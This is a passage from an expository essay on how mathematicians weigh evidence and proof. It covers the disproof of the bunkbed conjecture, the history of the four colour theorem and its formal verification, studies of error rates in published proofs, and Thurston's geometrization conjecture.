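Two routes lead from u to v. The direct side survives with probability 1/2 and the detour through w with probability 1/4, so at least one survives with probability 1 − (1/2 × 3/4) = 5/8, or about 63%. To reach v′, the copy of v upstairs, you have to get from u to w, climb the post, and get from w′ to v′. The downstairs and upstairs legs each succeed with probability 5/8, so the whole trip succeeds with probability 25/64, or about 39%.

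The conjecture is that v is always at least as easy to reach as v′, for any graph, any placement of the posts, and any probability that an edge survives. Reaching v′ requires climbing a post, which a path to v can avoid. Maria Chudnovsky, a graph theorist at Princeton, told Quanta Magazine that everything our brains tell us suggests the conjecture should be true (*Math's 'Bunkbed Conjecture' Has Been Debunked*, 2024).

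A simple reflection argument goes some way towards proving this intuition. If every route from u to v passes a post, swapping the two levels everywhere beyond the posts turns a route to v into a route to v′. The swapped arrangement of edges is as likely as the original, so v and v′ are equally likely to be reached from u. Only routes that avoid the posts can make the probabilities differ, and such a route from u can end only at v. This doesn't complete the proof, because the surviving edges may form several routes at once. If one of them runs from u′ to v′ without passing a post, swapping the levels around v′ also moves the starting point, and the outcomes no longer match up in pairs.

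### The proved cases

Mathematicians had proved the conjecture for several families of graphs. *The bunkbed conjecture on the complete graph* (2018), by Peter van Hintum and Piet Lammers, completed the case in which every vertex has an edge to every other. Richthammer's *Bunkbed conjecture for complete bipartite graphs and related classes of graphs* (2022) added graphs whose vertices form two groups, with an edge between every pair from different groups and no edges within a group. Others had proved it for wheels (a ring of vertices joined to a hub), for graphs with only one or two posts, and for any graph when edges are almost certain to survive. *Vertex gluing preserves the bunkbed conjecture* (2024) shows that a smallest counterexample could not consist of two graphs that meet at a single vertex, so no graph without cycles can be a counterexample.

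Olle Häggström had also proved the corresponding statements for random walks on bunkbed graphs and for the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism. By Pólya's standards this was good evidence, since the conjecture resembled statements known to be true. Physicists also had a use for the conjecture, because it would imply that in a regular grid with randomly erased edges, two points are less likely to be connected the further apart they are. Physicists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

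The proved cases were weaker support for the conjecture than their number suggests, because they were not a fair sample of all graphs. Most were very symmetrical or very simple graphs, and people could prove the conjecture for them because of those features.

### The search

Igor Pak, a mathematician at UCLA, had doubted the conjecture from the start because he thought it was too broad to hold for every graph. He began trying to disprove it in 2022. After a year of failures, he asked his student Nikita Gladkov to search by computer, and Gladkov brought in a friend from high school, Aleksandr Zimin.

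They checked all connected graphs with up to 8 vertices, and connected graphs with up to 15 edges from a public database. All of them satisfied a stronger, algebraic version of the conjecture. There are too many larger graphs to check this way, so the team adapted a method Adam Zsolt Wagner had used to disprove five open conjectures in graph theory. A neural network generates graphs, a simulation scores them, and the network is trained to generate graphs with higher scores. Here a graph scored well if v′ was easy to reach compared with v.

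The team ran this on graphs with 20 and 30 vertices and with 3, 4 or 5 posts. The program estimated the two probabilities for each graph from 4,000 random trials. In each trial it tossed a coin for every edge to decide whether the lower or the upper copy would survive. A run went through up to 2,000 rounds of adjustment and took about two hours on a university cluster with more than 26,000 processor cores. The network converged on graphs with about 100 edges, for which both probabilities were close to 1/2 and less than 0.01 apart. The probability for v was higher at every stage. The team stopped after six runs because the results were so similar.

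The narrowing gap was only weak evidence that the search was nearing a counterexample. By the reflection argument, any graph with posts across every route has a gap of exactly zero, so a network rewarded for shrinking the gap can score well without getting any closer to a counterexample. The search also gave the conjecture little support. It was evidence that no graph of this size violates the conjecture by a visible margin, but the results would have been the same if the conjecture failed only on much larger graphs or by a much smaller margin.

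### Hollom's hypergraph

In June 2024 Lawrence Hollom, a graduate student at Cambridge, disproved a version of the conjecture for hypergraphs, in which a single edge can join more than two vertices. The example in Hollom (2024), *The bunkbed conjecture is not robust to generalisation*, has ten vertices and six edges, each a triple of vertices. The triples, numbered 1 to 6, form a chain in which each shares a vertex with the next. The start is in triple 1 and the finish is in triple 6. The third vertex in each triple is a post. Triples 1 and 4 share one post, 2 and 6 share another, and 3 and 5 share the last.

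A separate coin toss for each triple decides whether it survives on the lower level or the upper one. Triples that share a post are always connected, because the post joins the levels. Other neighbours in the chain are connected only if they are on the same level. There are 64 equally likely outcomes, and one can count the successful ones by hand.

- The start is on the lower level, so triple 1 has to be there too. This leaves 16 outcomes for a finish on the lower level and 16 for a finish on the upper level.
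- If triple 2 is also on the lower level, it connects to triple 1, and its post leads to triple 6. This gives 8 successful outcomes for each finish.
- If triple 2 is on the upper level, the route has to go from triple 1 to triple 4, then to triples 3 and 5, and then to triples 2 and 6. Triple 4 is on the same level as triple 3 or triple 5 in 6 of the 8 outcomes for each finish. From there the route gets stuck only if triple 3 is on the lower level and triple 5 is on the opposite level from triple 6. For a lower finish, this puts triples 3 and 5 on different levels. Triple 4 then always matches one of them, so 2 of the 6 outcomes fail. For an upper finish, it puts both on the lower level. Triple 4 matches them only if it is there too, so just 1 of the 6 fails.

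The lower finish can be reached in 12 of the 64 equally likely outcomes and its twin upstairs in 13, so the twin is easier to reach.

Linusson had conjectured that the hypergraph version was true. Hollom remarked that much of the intuition behind the original conjecture applies equally to the versions he had just refuted, though he still described the original as widely expected to be true. His refutations were a good reason to trust that intuition less, months before anyone refuted the original.

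### From triples to ordinary edges

Gladkov read Hollom's paper until three in the morning. He and Zimin had already proved that no piece of ordinary graph behaves exactly like a triple, so he could not take the obvious next step of replacing each triple with one. A triple connects all three of its vertices or none of them, whereas ordinary edges sometimes connect only two of the three.

Gladkov and colleagues used an approximation shaped like a fan, with a chain of 1,204 vertices and an edge from each of them to one further vertex, the post. The two ends of the chain and the post stand in for the three vertices of the triple. The harmful case is when the two ends are connected to each other but not to the post. They proved that the graph is still a counterexample if this case is sufficiently rare compared with the cases that imitate a triple. The required ratio is 400, and the ratio for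 a fan with a chain of n vertices is more than n/3 − 1, so 1,204 is enough. Each of the six fans adds 1,202 new vertices to Hollom's ten and has 2,407 edges, so the full graph has 7,222 vertices and 14,442 edges.

Their proof uses a more elaborate reflection to pair off almost all the outcomes, so that v and v′ are exactly equal among them. In more than 64/65 of the remaining outcomes, measured by probability, all six fans behave like Hollom's triples, and v′ leads by 1/64. This gives v′ a lead of more than 64/65 × 1/64, or 1/65, across the remaining outcomes. The rest make up less than 1/65 of them, so v′ stays ahead even if they all favour v.

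The remaining outcomes require all six pairs, each a fan and its twin upstairs, to be in a suitable state at the same time. Each pair is in such a state with probability about 2 × 10⁻⁷²², so the difference between the two probabilities is less than 10⁻⁴³³¹.

Press reports gave different numbers. Quanta Magazine printed 14,422 edges and a gap of 10⁻⁶⁵⁰⁰ percent. The second figure probably comes from another version of the conjecture, in which the posts can disappear too. In the preprint of *The bunkbed conjecture is false*, Gladkov, Pak and Zimin (2024) gave a gap of about 10⁻⁶⁵⁰⁹ for that version. They also sketched a counterexample to it with 7,523 vertices but omitted the details. The published paper gives a full proof with a graph of about 344,000 vertices, which suggests that the sketched argument failed when they wrote out the details.

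### How many trials would have been enough?

A simulation with N trials estimates a probability near 1/2 with a typical error of about 1/(2√N). With 4,000 trials the error is about 0.008, so the team could not interpret gaps much below 0.01. Detecting a gap of size g requires an error smaller than g, so N must be roughly 1/g² or more.

| Case | Gap | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| A gap just visible in the search | 10⁻² | 10⁴ |
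| Counterexample with 82 vertices | about 10⁻⁴⁷ | about 10⁹⁴ |
| Counterexample with 28 vertices and unequal survival chances | about 10⁻⁷⁸ | about 10¹⁵⁶ |
| Counterexample with 7,222 vertices | below 10⁻⁴³³¹ | more than 10⁸⁶⁶² |

A computer running a billion billion trials every second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10³⁵. So even if the team had tested the 82-vertex graph, their simulation would have shown a tie. The preprint calls the search "doomed to failure", and the published paper calls it "misguided".

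Gladkov and colleagues were able to use a computer to find the 82-vertex and 28-vertex versions, but only once they knew from Hollom's example what kind of graph to look at. Their search must have used exact calculation, since the gaps in probability were too small for any sampling to resolve.

### Would a probable counterexample have counted?

Suppose the search had found a graph with 100 edges for which v′ seemed to be ahead. The team could not have computed the probabilities exactly, because that would have meant checking about 10³⁰ arrangements of edges, so they could only have run more trials. Spalding (2024), in *Math's "Bunkbed Conjecture" Has Been Proven False After 40 Years*, quotes a blog post in which Pak wrote that most journals would refuse even to consider a "five sigma counterexample". Five sigma is the standard for announcing a discovery in particle physics, and corresponds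 to about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of a false alarm. Pak said the real reason they stopped was that Gladkov and Zimin would soon be looking for work, and "Ph.D. students need jobs in reality, not in theory". The team's paper doesn't mention jobs. The reasons it gives include that they had rushed into testing without considering whether mathematicians would accept a claim known only with high probability, and that they had seen no sign that an experimental approach could ever succeed.

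This kind of evidence can go beyond 99.99%. If v′ led by one percentage point in a million new trials, the probability of such a lead arising by chance on a graph that satisfies the conjecture would be below 1 in 10²¹. The trials would have to be new, because a search through thousands of graphs tends to pick out those on which v′ led by chance. More trials would lower the probability further, much as more rounds do in the Miller–Rabin test. Anyone persuaded by Fallis's argument for accepting tiny error rates should therefore have accepted the counterexample, and the size of the risk of error can't have been the reason for the journals' likely refusal.

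Doron Zeilberger, who predicted in 1993 that mathematicians would come to publish results of this kind, told Quanta Magazine that he still expects it, perhaps within 50 years. Noga Alon of Princeton said that how to view proofs that are true only with high probability is a philosophical question, and worried that they might give less understanding of what is going on. Pak has suggested separate journals for such results, so that mathematics does not lose them. He says there is no correct answer and mainly wants mathematicians to think about the question before the next case arrives. The published paper is less relaxed in tone, and describes a world of costly projects to raise the probability of a theorem as a "dystopian reality" that the failed search had spared Pak and his coauthors.

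Alon's worry applies here. A simulation would have indicated that a graph with 100 edges favours v′, without explaining why. Hollom's example is small enough to show exactly where the intuition fails, and the proof built on it also settled questions that nobody had used a computer to study. For instance, the resulting counterexample can be drawn without crossing edges, although Linusson had speculated that the conjecture might be more likely to hold for such graphs. It has three posts, the fewest possible, since the conjecture is true for one or two.

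Still, a probable counterexample would have been valuable, because it would have discouraged people from spending years on a proof and given them a specific graph to analyze. Pak's separate journals would publish such a result without calling it a theorem, which seems better than leaving it unpublished.

### "What if they are all wrong?"

Pak has long complained that mathematicians put most of their effort into proving famous conjectures and too little into refuting them. He wants them to ask the question in the title of his essay, *What if they are all wrong?*, and thinks that asking it can lead to advances as important as proofs. In his blog post on the bunkbed result, he wrote that one should always look for a counterexample, especially when everyone else is completely sure.

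The strength of the evidence for a conjecture depends on how hard people have tried to refute it. Gladkov and colleagues say that various researchers had repeatedly tested versions of the bunkbed conjecture, but that failed attempts to refute it remain largely unreported. So a newcomer in 2020 could see a list of proved cases and no counterexample, but could not tell how thoroughly anyone had searched for one.

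Doubting a conjecture is easy, but acting on the doubt can take years, and someone who doubts every old conjecture will sometimes be right by luck. Pak's general scepticism would have served him badly with Goldbach's conjecture, where the random model's predictions match the actual counts. No comparable model supported the bunkbed conjecture, which made a claim about every graph but rested on an intuition about climbing and proofs for some convenient graphs. Large graphs can contain almost any mechanism someone wants to build, so Pak's more specific complaint, that the conjecture claimed too much, was a better reason for doubt than its age or popularity.

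The refutation does not rule out narrower claims. *The bunkbed conjecture still holds for cactus graphs* (2025) proves a strong form of the conjecture for graphs built from loops and pieces of at most four vertices, joined at single points. It also shows that a finite list of smallest counterexamples accounts for every failure of the strong form, though nobody has the complete list. Mathematicians still believe the statement about grids that led Kasteleyn to his conjecture, but they will need to prove it another way.

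## The four colour theorem: how far a proof guards against error

Almost everyone's intuition about the bunkbed conjecture was wrong, and mathematicians ask for proofs partly to avoid such mistakes. But they can be wrong about proofs too, and from 1879 to 1890 they accepted a faulty proof that four colours are enough for any map.

In 1852 Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the counties of England and noticed that he needed only four colours to make neighbouring counties different. He asked whether four colours are enough for every map. Each country has to be in one piece, and countries that meet only at a point do not count as neighbours.

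### Kempe's proof

Alfred Kempe, a barrister who had studied under the mathematician Arthur Cayley, published his proof in the *American Journal of Mathematics*. Wilson (2016) explains in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* how much of the proof later mathematicians kept.

Kempe tried to show that no map can be the smallest one that needs five colours. It is enough to consider maps in which three countries meet at every corner. Euler's formula implies that countries in such a map have slightly fewer than six neighbours on average, so at least one country, X, has five or fewer. If the map is the smallest that needs five colours, four are enough for the map without X. If X's neighbours use only three of those four colours, X can have the fourth, so the difficult case is when they use all four.

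Suppose X has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in that order. The red neighbour and every country that can be reached from it by passing only through red and green countries form what mathematicians now call a Kempe chain. Swapping red and green throughout the chain leaves a valid colouring. If the chain does not include X's green neighbour, the swap turns the red neighbour green and frees red for X. If it does, the chain and X form a closed loop with the blue neighbour on one side and the yellow one on the other. A blue-yellow chain can't cross the loop, so swapping colours in the chain that starts at the blue neighbour frees blue.

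With five neighbours, one colour has to appear twice. Suppose the neighbours are red, blue, green, blue and yellow. Kempe argued that if no single swap frees a colour for X, one swap will turn the first blue neighbour yellow and another will turn the second one red, so that X can be blue.

Percy Heawood pointed out in 1890 that the two swaps can interfere. The first turns some yellow countries blue, and the second turns some red countries blue. If one of those yellow countries borders one of those red ones, both end up blue. Recalculating the second chain after the first swap doesn't help, because the first swap can open a route from the second blue neighbour to the red one.

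Heawood showed that Kempe's method still works for five colours. If five are available, a single swap is always enough, so every map can be coloured with five.

### Reducible and unavoidable configurations

Kempe had shown that every map contains a country with two, three, four or five sides, and had tried to show that none of these can occur in a smallest counterexample. In modern terms, his list was unavoidable, and each item on it was supposed to be reducible. An item is reducible if any four-colouring of the rest of the map can be extended to it, after some chain swaps if necessary. Kempe's proof of reducibility failed only for the pentagon. Later mathematicians replaced the pentagon with larger groups of countries, called configurations, until everything on the list was reducible.

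In 1913 George Birkhoff studied one of the first reducible configurations, a diamond of four pentagons surrounded by a ring of six countries. The ring can be coloured in 31 ways, not counting those that differ only in the names of the colours. Sixteen of these colourings extend directly to the diamond, and chain swaps turn the other 15 into ones that do. A ring of 14 countries has 199,291 colourings to check.

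To show that a list is unavoidable, mathematicians use a bookkeeping method that Heinrich Heesch invented. They give each country with k sides a charge of 6 − k, and Euler's formula implies that the charges add up to 12. Suppose a map has no country with fewer than five sides and no pentagon that touches another pentagon or a hexagon. Then only the pentagons have positive charge, +1 each, and all their neighbours have at least seven sides. Let every pentagon give a fifth of a unit to each neighbour, which leaves it with 0. A seven-sided country started at −1, so it would need six pentagons around it to become positive, and two of those would have to touch. Larger countries start too low to become positive. No country has a positive charge, yet the total is still 12, which is impossible. So every map contains either a country with fewer than five sides or a pentagon that touches another pentagon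 or a hexagon.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois needed 487 rules for moving charge. They worked through about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand, while a computer spent some 1,200 hours testing about 2,000 configurations for reducibility. They estimated that someone working full-time would need five years to check the output for one of the harder configurations by hand.

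They had reason to be careful. In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto had shown that the theorem would follow if a particular configuration was reducible. Heesch recognized it as one he had listed as reducible, and rumours of a proof spread. Shimamoto asked for a new check, and a 26-hour computer run showed that the configuration was not reducible in the required way.

Appel and Haken announced their proof in July 1976. Appel's daughter Laurel had gone through 700 pages of it and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors. She corrected all but 50 herself, and the rest took five days to fix. Haken was impressed by how little the mistakes affected the proof. If a configuration turned out not to be reducible, he and Appel could usually replace it with others, so the proof did not depend on any particular one.

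A German engineering student, Ulrich Schmidt, later found a mistake that took Haken two weeks to correct, and nobody has found a worse one. The hand-worked part had still not been independently checked in full when Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check it in the 1990s. They gave up after a week and spent the next year on their own proof, which used 633 configurations and 32 rules. They trusted computers more than people to check long lists of cases, so they used a computer for both halves of the proof.

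### Formal proofs of the theorem and of the Kepler conjecture

Gonthier points out in *Formal Proof* that repeating a computation is weak evidence that it is correct, because the programmer's mistakes, which are the most common kind, can recur on every run. In 2000 he set out to prove, in the proof assistant Coq, that part of Robertson and his colleagues' program was correct. He then needed to check that he had correctly stated what the program was supposed to do, and the only way to do so was to formalize the whole theorem. He finished in 2005.

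The formal proof has about 60,000 lines. A reader who trusts Coq can skip nearly all of them, but still has to check that the statement at the end is the four colour theorem. Gonthier's first version of the statement relied on 5,000 lines of specialized definitions, so he proved a second version that relies on about 40 lines of elementary topology and 100 lines about the real numbers.

The Kepler conjecture has a similar history. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that combined a long text with extensive computation. The referees could not check everything, but found no serious errors in what they did check. According to Scientific American's *Thinking about How and Why We Prove*, Hales was dissatisfied that the referees were only 99% sure the proof was correct. The full proof appeared in 2006 without their complete certification. So mathematicians published a theorem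 despite about a 1% doubt, whereas Igor Pak expected most journals to refuse a counterexample to the bunkbed conjecture that had a far smaller chance of being wrong.

Hales launched a project in 2003 to produce a formal proof, and it finished in 2014. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) report in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* that they corrected hundreds of small errors. The most significant was in a central estimate and could be repaired. They formalized a rewritten argument, so they do not claim that the original proof was free of errors. Gonthier likewise followed the proof from the 1990s, so his work does little to show whether every detail of Appel and Haken's proof was right. In both cases the formal proof shows that the earlier authors' conclusion was true.

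### Did the computer make mathematics empirical?

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that Appel and Haken had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. On the traditional view, a proof gives knowledge that is certain and does not depend on experience, and a person can survey it, which means checking all of it. Nobody can survey the reducibility calculations. People believe them because a computer reported success and computers have been reliable, which is the kind of evidence a physicist has for trusting an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem accepts experiments as part of mathematics. He imagined a community that trusts a genius called Simon so completely that it accepts "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, although we have better grounds for trusting computers.

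Critics replied that traditional proofs also rest on evidence of this kind. Someone who does a long calculation on paper relies on her memory and her past record of getting such calculations right. In 1968 Oystein Ore and Joel Stemple proved by Franklin's older methods that four colours are enough for maps with up to 40 countries. Their proof had so many cases that they left the details in a library at Yale, and most people who accepted the result must have done so on trust.

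Swart (1980), who had been working on a rival proof of the four colour theorem, argued that all mathematical truths are independent of experience, however people arrive at them. He also proposed a category between conjecture and theorem. The two ideas are compatible if the category describes how well people have established a statement rather than what kind of truth it is.

Tymoczko seems right that confidence in the four colour theorem depends partly on experience with machines, but wrong that this kind of dependence was new. Gonthier did not remove the dependence. He says experience can show that Coq is reliable, since people run it on many different proofs. This is an improvement on a program written for one theorem, because people have many more chances to notice a fault in Coq.

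Critics also complain that the proof does not explain why four colours are enough. The mathematician Ian Stewart wrote that the answer looks like "a kind of monstrous coincidence", since nobody can say why an unavoidable list of reducible configurations exists. Two decades after Appel and Haken's proof, Thomas still described the result as "not yet fully understood" in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*.

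### How often are published proofs wrong?

There is little data on how often mathematics papers contain errors. Lamport (2022), in *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, uses 84 reviews by George Bergman, an algebraist who read the papers he reviewed with unusual care. Bergman reported serious errors in 28 of the papers, or a third. In 11 papers, 13% of the total, a stated result was false. In the other 17, he found a mistake in the argument but did not report that the result was false.

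These two figures are easy to confuse. For years Lamport told audiences that about a third of published papers contain incorrect theorems. In *Errors in Proofs* (2019) he apologized, saying he should have said incorrect proofs or theorems. His sample is also small, covering one reviewer in one field, and Lamport himself decided which mistakes were serious.

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), which covers 50 papers from the journal, suggests that a "false" theorem may have only a minor flaw. In seven of the papers (14%), the theorem was false as printed because the paper left out an assumption. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial, and a specialist would probably supply them without noticing. By October 2026, AI systems had produced formal proofs of 40 of the 50 theorems, so at least 80% are true once the statements are corrected, and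 the other ten may well be true too.

In *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) had an AI system examine tens of thousands of papers, and it reported errors in 3.6% to 13.6% of them, depending on the field. These rates are hard to trust. The paper puts the rate for category theory at 0% in one place and 6.1% in another. The system also flagged seven papers by Euler, but in four of those cases its own attempt was also judged wrong.

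When a proof fails, the theorem may be true, false or unresolved. Kempe's proof and Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem both failed, but the theorems are true. Bernstein's *Proof errors* lists a result in algebra that Jan-Erik Roos published in 1961 and that many people used until Amnon Neeman found a counterexample in 2002. In 2007 Semyon Alesker withdrew a theorem he had published in the *Annals* eight years earlier, and wrote that he did not know whether it was true.

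In Bergman's reviews, a result usually still held when its proof contained an error. One likely reason is that mathematicians seldom try to prove something without other reasons to believe it. Evidence short of proof therefore protects them against some of the consequences of a bad proof.

### A thousand steps

Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and each is 99.9% likely to be correct. If the errors are independent, the chance that every step is correct is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. David Hume raised a version of this problem in the 18th century. But mathematicians are much more than 37% confident in many proofs of this length.

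Part of the answer is that 37% is the chance of a flawless proof, and the theorem can be true even if the proof has a flaw. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs*, offer another explanation, which is that the claims in a proof usually form a network rather than a single chain. One claim may support several others, and two claims may be connected by many routes.

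In Viteri and DeDeo's model, a reader goes over the claims repeatedly and accepts or rejects each one according to its neighbours in the network, including the claims it depends on and the claims that depend on it. So the reader reasons forwards, by deduction, and backwards, from a plausible consequence to the claim behind it, which they call abduction. If the error rate for a step is 1%, each accepted neighbour multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 99, and each rejected one divides them by 99. Three accepted neighbours give odds of nearly a million to one.

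The influence of one claim on another shrinks exponentially with the length of the route between them, but the number of routes can also grow exponentially. Once the error rate is down to roughly 10% per step, the number of routes grows faster than the influence along each one shrinks, and confidence rises sharply across the whole network. This can't happen in a simple chain, where only one route connects any two claims. Viteri and DeDeo call the sharp rise an epistemic phase transition, by analogy with sudden changes in magnets.

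They tested the model on 48 formal proofs from Coq and five networks they built from human texts. This table compares some of their results with the chance that every claim is correct, if errors are independent and the error rate is 1%.

| Proof | Claims in the network | Chance that all are correct | Reader's confidence in the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | 142 | 24% | 94.1% |
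| Euclid's *Elements*, from the Greek text | 475 | 0.8% | over 99.9% |
| Four colour theorem, in Coq | 12,407 | 1 in 10⁵⁴ | 98.9% |
| Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in Coq | 28,984 | 1 in 3 × 10¹²⁶ | over 99.9% |

Most claims in these networks depend on only a few others, but some support hundreds, and those create many of the extra routes. Wiles's proof does less well partly because he does not cite common lemmas every time he uses them, so its network has fewer links.

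The networks also fall into clusters with few links between them. Doubt about one cluster does not easily spread to the next. This may be why mathematicians distinguish local errors, which they expect to fix, from global ones. Viteri and DeDeo suggest that the dangerous errors are likely to be at the bottlenecks between clusters.

More trust in intuition does not always help. If the reader of the four colour proof makes errors in 10% of her deductions, her confidence rises at first as she trusts her backward reasoning more, but falls once that trust becomes extreme. A passing doubt about the theorem then spreads down through the proof, and her deductions are too weak to correct it.

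The model explains why mathematicians feel sure, but it does not show that they are right to. The reader starts out 75% inclined to accept each claim, and disbelief can spread through the network just as belief can. She also counts a claim's consequences as evidence for it, even though she derived them from it. Viteri and DeDeo acknowledge that this would beg the question if someone offered it as an argument. They add that a faulty proof might produce the same jump in confidence, and that testing this would require a collection of invalid proofs. Kempe's would be a good one to include, because most of his steps were sound and his conclusion was plausible, so his readers had the kind of support the model describes.

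Haken's reassurance had a better basis. When he and Appel found a bad configuration, they could replace it, so they could prove the theorem in other ways that avoided the faulty step. Links between claims in a single proof do not give this protection unless the proof would still work without one of them.

### Who looks for errors?

If readers can be too easily convinced, someone has to look for mistakes, but mathematicians have little incentive to do it. Checking another person's paper line by line is slow and usually earns no credit, while proving a new theorem can establish a career. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), Vladimir Voevodsky's errors lasted for years because no one checks a trusted author's difficult technical arguments in detail.

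The usual reply is that mathematicians test a result by using it. Graduate students work through the main theorems of their field, and a false theorem may eventually contradict something else. Doron Zeilberger, whom the blogger John D. Cook quotes, describes most papers as "leaves in the web of knowledge" that nobody reads or builds on. The results people build on get more scrutiny, so if Zeilberger is right, a third of papers could contain errors without doing much harm.

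This reply works better for theorems than for proofs. Applying a true theorem will never give a wrong answer, however bad its proof is. The economist Scott Kominers had taught a 1976 theorem of Robert Aumann's dozens of times and used it in his own research. *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026) reports that in 2026 a formal verification system found that Aumann had relied on an assumption he never proved. Kominers's colleagues were not alarmed and assumed that Aumann knew about it.

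A false theorem can survive heavy use if people apply it only where it happens to hold. Roos's result lasted 41 years, and he later proved a corrected version with an extra condition that the usual examples satisfy. So although use is a good test of whether a theorem works in familiar cases, it can't reliably show that the theorem is true as generally as its author claimed.

Computers have made it much easier to look for errors. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math published counterexamples to more than 30 claims in the literature on finite simple groups, and Bernstein's list includes them. One counterexample refuted an assertion in a published proof of a key theorem, though Axiom Math (2026) notes that other proofs of the theorem remain valid. Some errors are little more than misprints. In an example from *FormaTheoria* (2026), a program found counterexamples to a statement about certain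 groups because the source had put a divisor in the wrong one of two conditions.

*Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) proposes that mathematicians who report results obtained with a language model should have to supply a formal version of the proof, since such proofs are often subtly wrong. This would change the incentives by making the person who wants credit for the theorem check the proof.

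## Thurston's geometrization conjecture: proof as a means of understanding

Many mathematicians disliked the computer proof of the four colour theorem. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, William Thurston (1994) thought that hardly any of them doubted the theorem, and that they wanted a proof a human could understand. He wrote this while defending how he had handled his own theorem about the possible shapes of three-dimensional spaces.

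### Eight geometries

A surface is closed if it is finite and has no edge, like the surface of a ball or a doughnut. You can give any closed surface one of three uniform geometries by stretching it freely. A ball's surface can be perfectly round, so that the angles of a triangle on it add up to more than 180°. A doughnut's surface can be flat, like a video game screen where anything that leaves at one edge returns at the opposite edge, so the angles add up to exactly 180°. A surface with two or more holes can have hyperbolic geometry, in which the angles add up to less than 180°.

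A three-manifold is a space that looks like ordinary space in any small region. A room would be a closed three-manifold if anyone who walked out through a wall came back in through the opposite one, and the floor and ceiling were joined in the same way. Many three-manifolds have no single uniform geometry. Thurston's geometrization conjecture, published in 1982, is that one can cut any closed three-manifold along spheres and doughnut surfaces into pieces that each have one of eight uniform geometries. Three of the eight are the round, flat and hyperbolic geometries. The other five behave differently in different directions.

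The Poincaré conjecture of 1904 is a special case. It is the claim that a closed three-manifold is a three-dimensional sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. This follows from Thurston's conjecture because only the round geometry allows every loop in a closed space to shrink.

Thurston proved his conjecture for Haken manifolds, a large class that Wolfgang Haken had studied before he worked on the four colour theorem. Each of them can be cut repeatedly along surfaces until only balls remain. Thurston won the Fields Medal in 1982, partly for this theorem. The general conjecture was still open in 1994. He was convinced that someone would prove it, but thought the proof was unlikely to extend his own.

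### Perelman's proof

He was right on both counts. Grigori Perelman posted a proof online in three papers in 2002 and 2003, using Richard Hamilton's method, Ricci flow. The flow starts with any way of measuring distances in the space and gradually changes it, shrinking regions curved like a sphere and expanding negatively curved ones. This tends to even out the curvature, much as heat spreads through a metal bar. Hamilton had proved in 1982 that the flow makes a closed three-manifold round if its Ricci curvature is positive everywhere.

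In other spaces the flow can break down. A space shaped like a dumbbell, for example, may pinch off at the neck while its two ends are still large. Hamilton proposed stopping the flow just before the neck collapses, cutting the neck, capping the two ends and starting again. *An Illustrated Introduction to the Ricci Flow* (2022) explains that he could not make this surgery work for everything that can go wrong in three dimensions. Perelman made it work in all these cases. If every loop in the space can shrink to a point, the whole space disappears in a finite time, and working backwards shows that it was a sphere. In other cases the flow eventually separates the space into pieces whose geometry mathematicians understand.

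Perelman left out many details, which others spent years supplying. *Notes on Perelman's papers* fills in much of the argument. In 2006, *Hamilton-Perelman's Proof of the Poincaré Conjecture and the Geometrization Conjecture* pointed out that one of Perelman's claims had a published proof only in a special case, and used Thurston's theorem about Haken manifolds to get around the gap. Morgan and Tian (2008) proved the missing step in *Completion of the Proof of the Geometrization Conjecture*, so the argument no longer needs Thurston's theorem. Thurston had expected this, and had written that his proof would probably have only "temporary logical value".

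### Jaffe and Quinn's warning

In July 1993 the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* published *Theoretical mathematics*, in which Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn used Thurston's theorem as a cautionary tale. They described mathematics as a two-stage process in which people first guess at what is true and then make the guesses reliable by proving them. They compared proof to experiment in physics, since both check speculation. They wrote the article because string theorists such as Edward Witten, whose physical theories nobody could test, had begun to produce striking conjectures about knots and other mathematical objects, and some mathematicians wanted to work in the same style.

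Jaffe and Quinn accepted conjectures that were clearly presented as conjectures. They praised the Weil conjectures in number theory, which everyone knew were unproved and which guided research until others proved them. They objected to mathematicians who present a speculative result as established and take the credit for it. Anyone who later writes out a full proof gets credit only for filling in details, so hardly anyone bothers. Meanwhile nobody knows which results are safe to use, and work on the subject stops.

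Jaffe and Quinn gave several examples. Henri Poincaré founded modern topology with a very intuitive paper in 1895, but the subject took 15 or 20 years to develop, a delay they blamed on his having "claimed too much, proved too little". In 1973 two respected mathematicians, Roland Dobrushin and Robert Minlos, announced a result in quantum field theory that Jaffe was also working towards. Jaffe and his colleagues waited two years for a proof, then went back to work and found two of their own. Dobrushin and Minlos later retracted their announcement. Jaffe and Quinn also wrote that Thurston had never fully published his proof, and that for many people the theorem had become a roadblock.

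In *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, Morris Hirsch disputed the story about Poincaré, arguing that Poincaré was as rigorous as he could be by the standards of the time and that topology developed slowly because other mathematicians had little use for it yet. Perelman's proof is also hard to reconcile with Jaffe and Quinn's argument. He claimed the whole theorem in papers with large gaps, and several teams still spent years filling them. But the Poincaré conjecture was the most famous problem in topology and carried a million-dollar prize, so working on the details brought far more recognition than it usually would.

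Jaffe and Quinn wanted authors to label speculative work. If a paper lacked complete proofs, its authors should write "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show", and preferably put a warning in the title. Jaffe and Quinn also thought that most of the credit should go to whoever proves the result, and that journals should stop publishing announcements of results before accepting the full papers.

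### The Italian school

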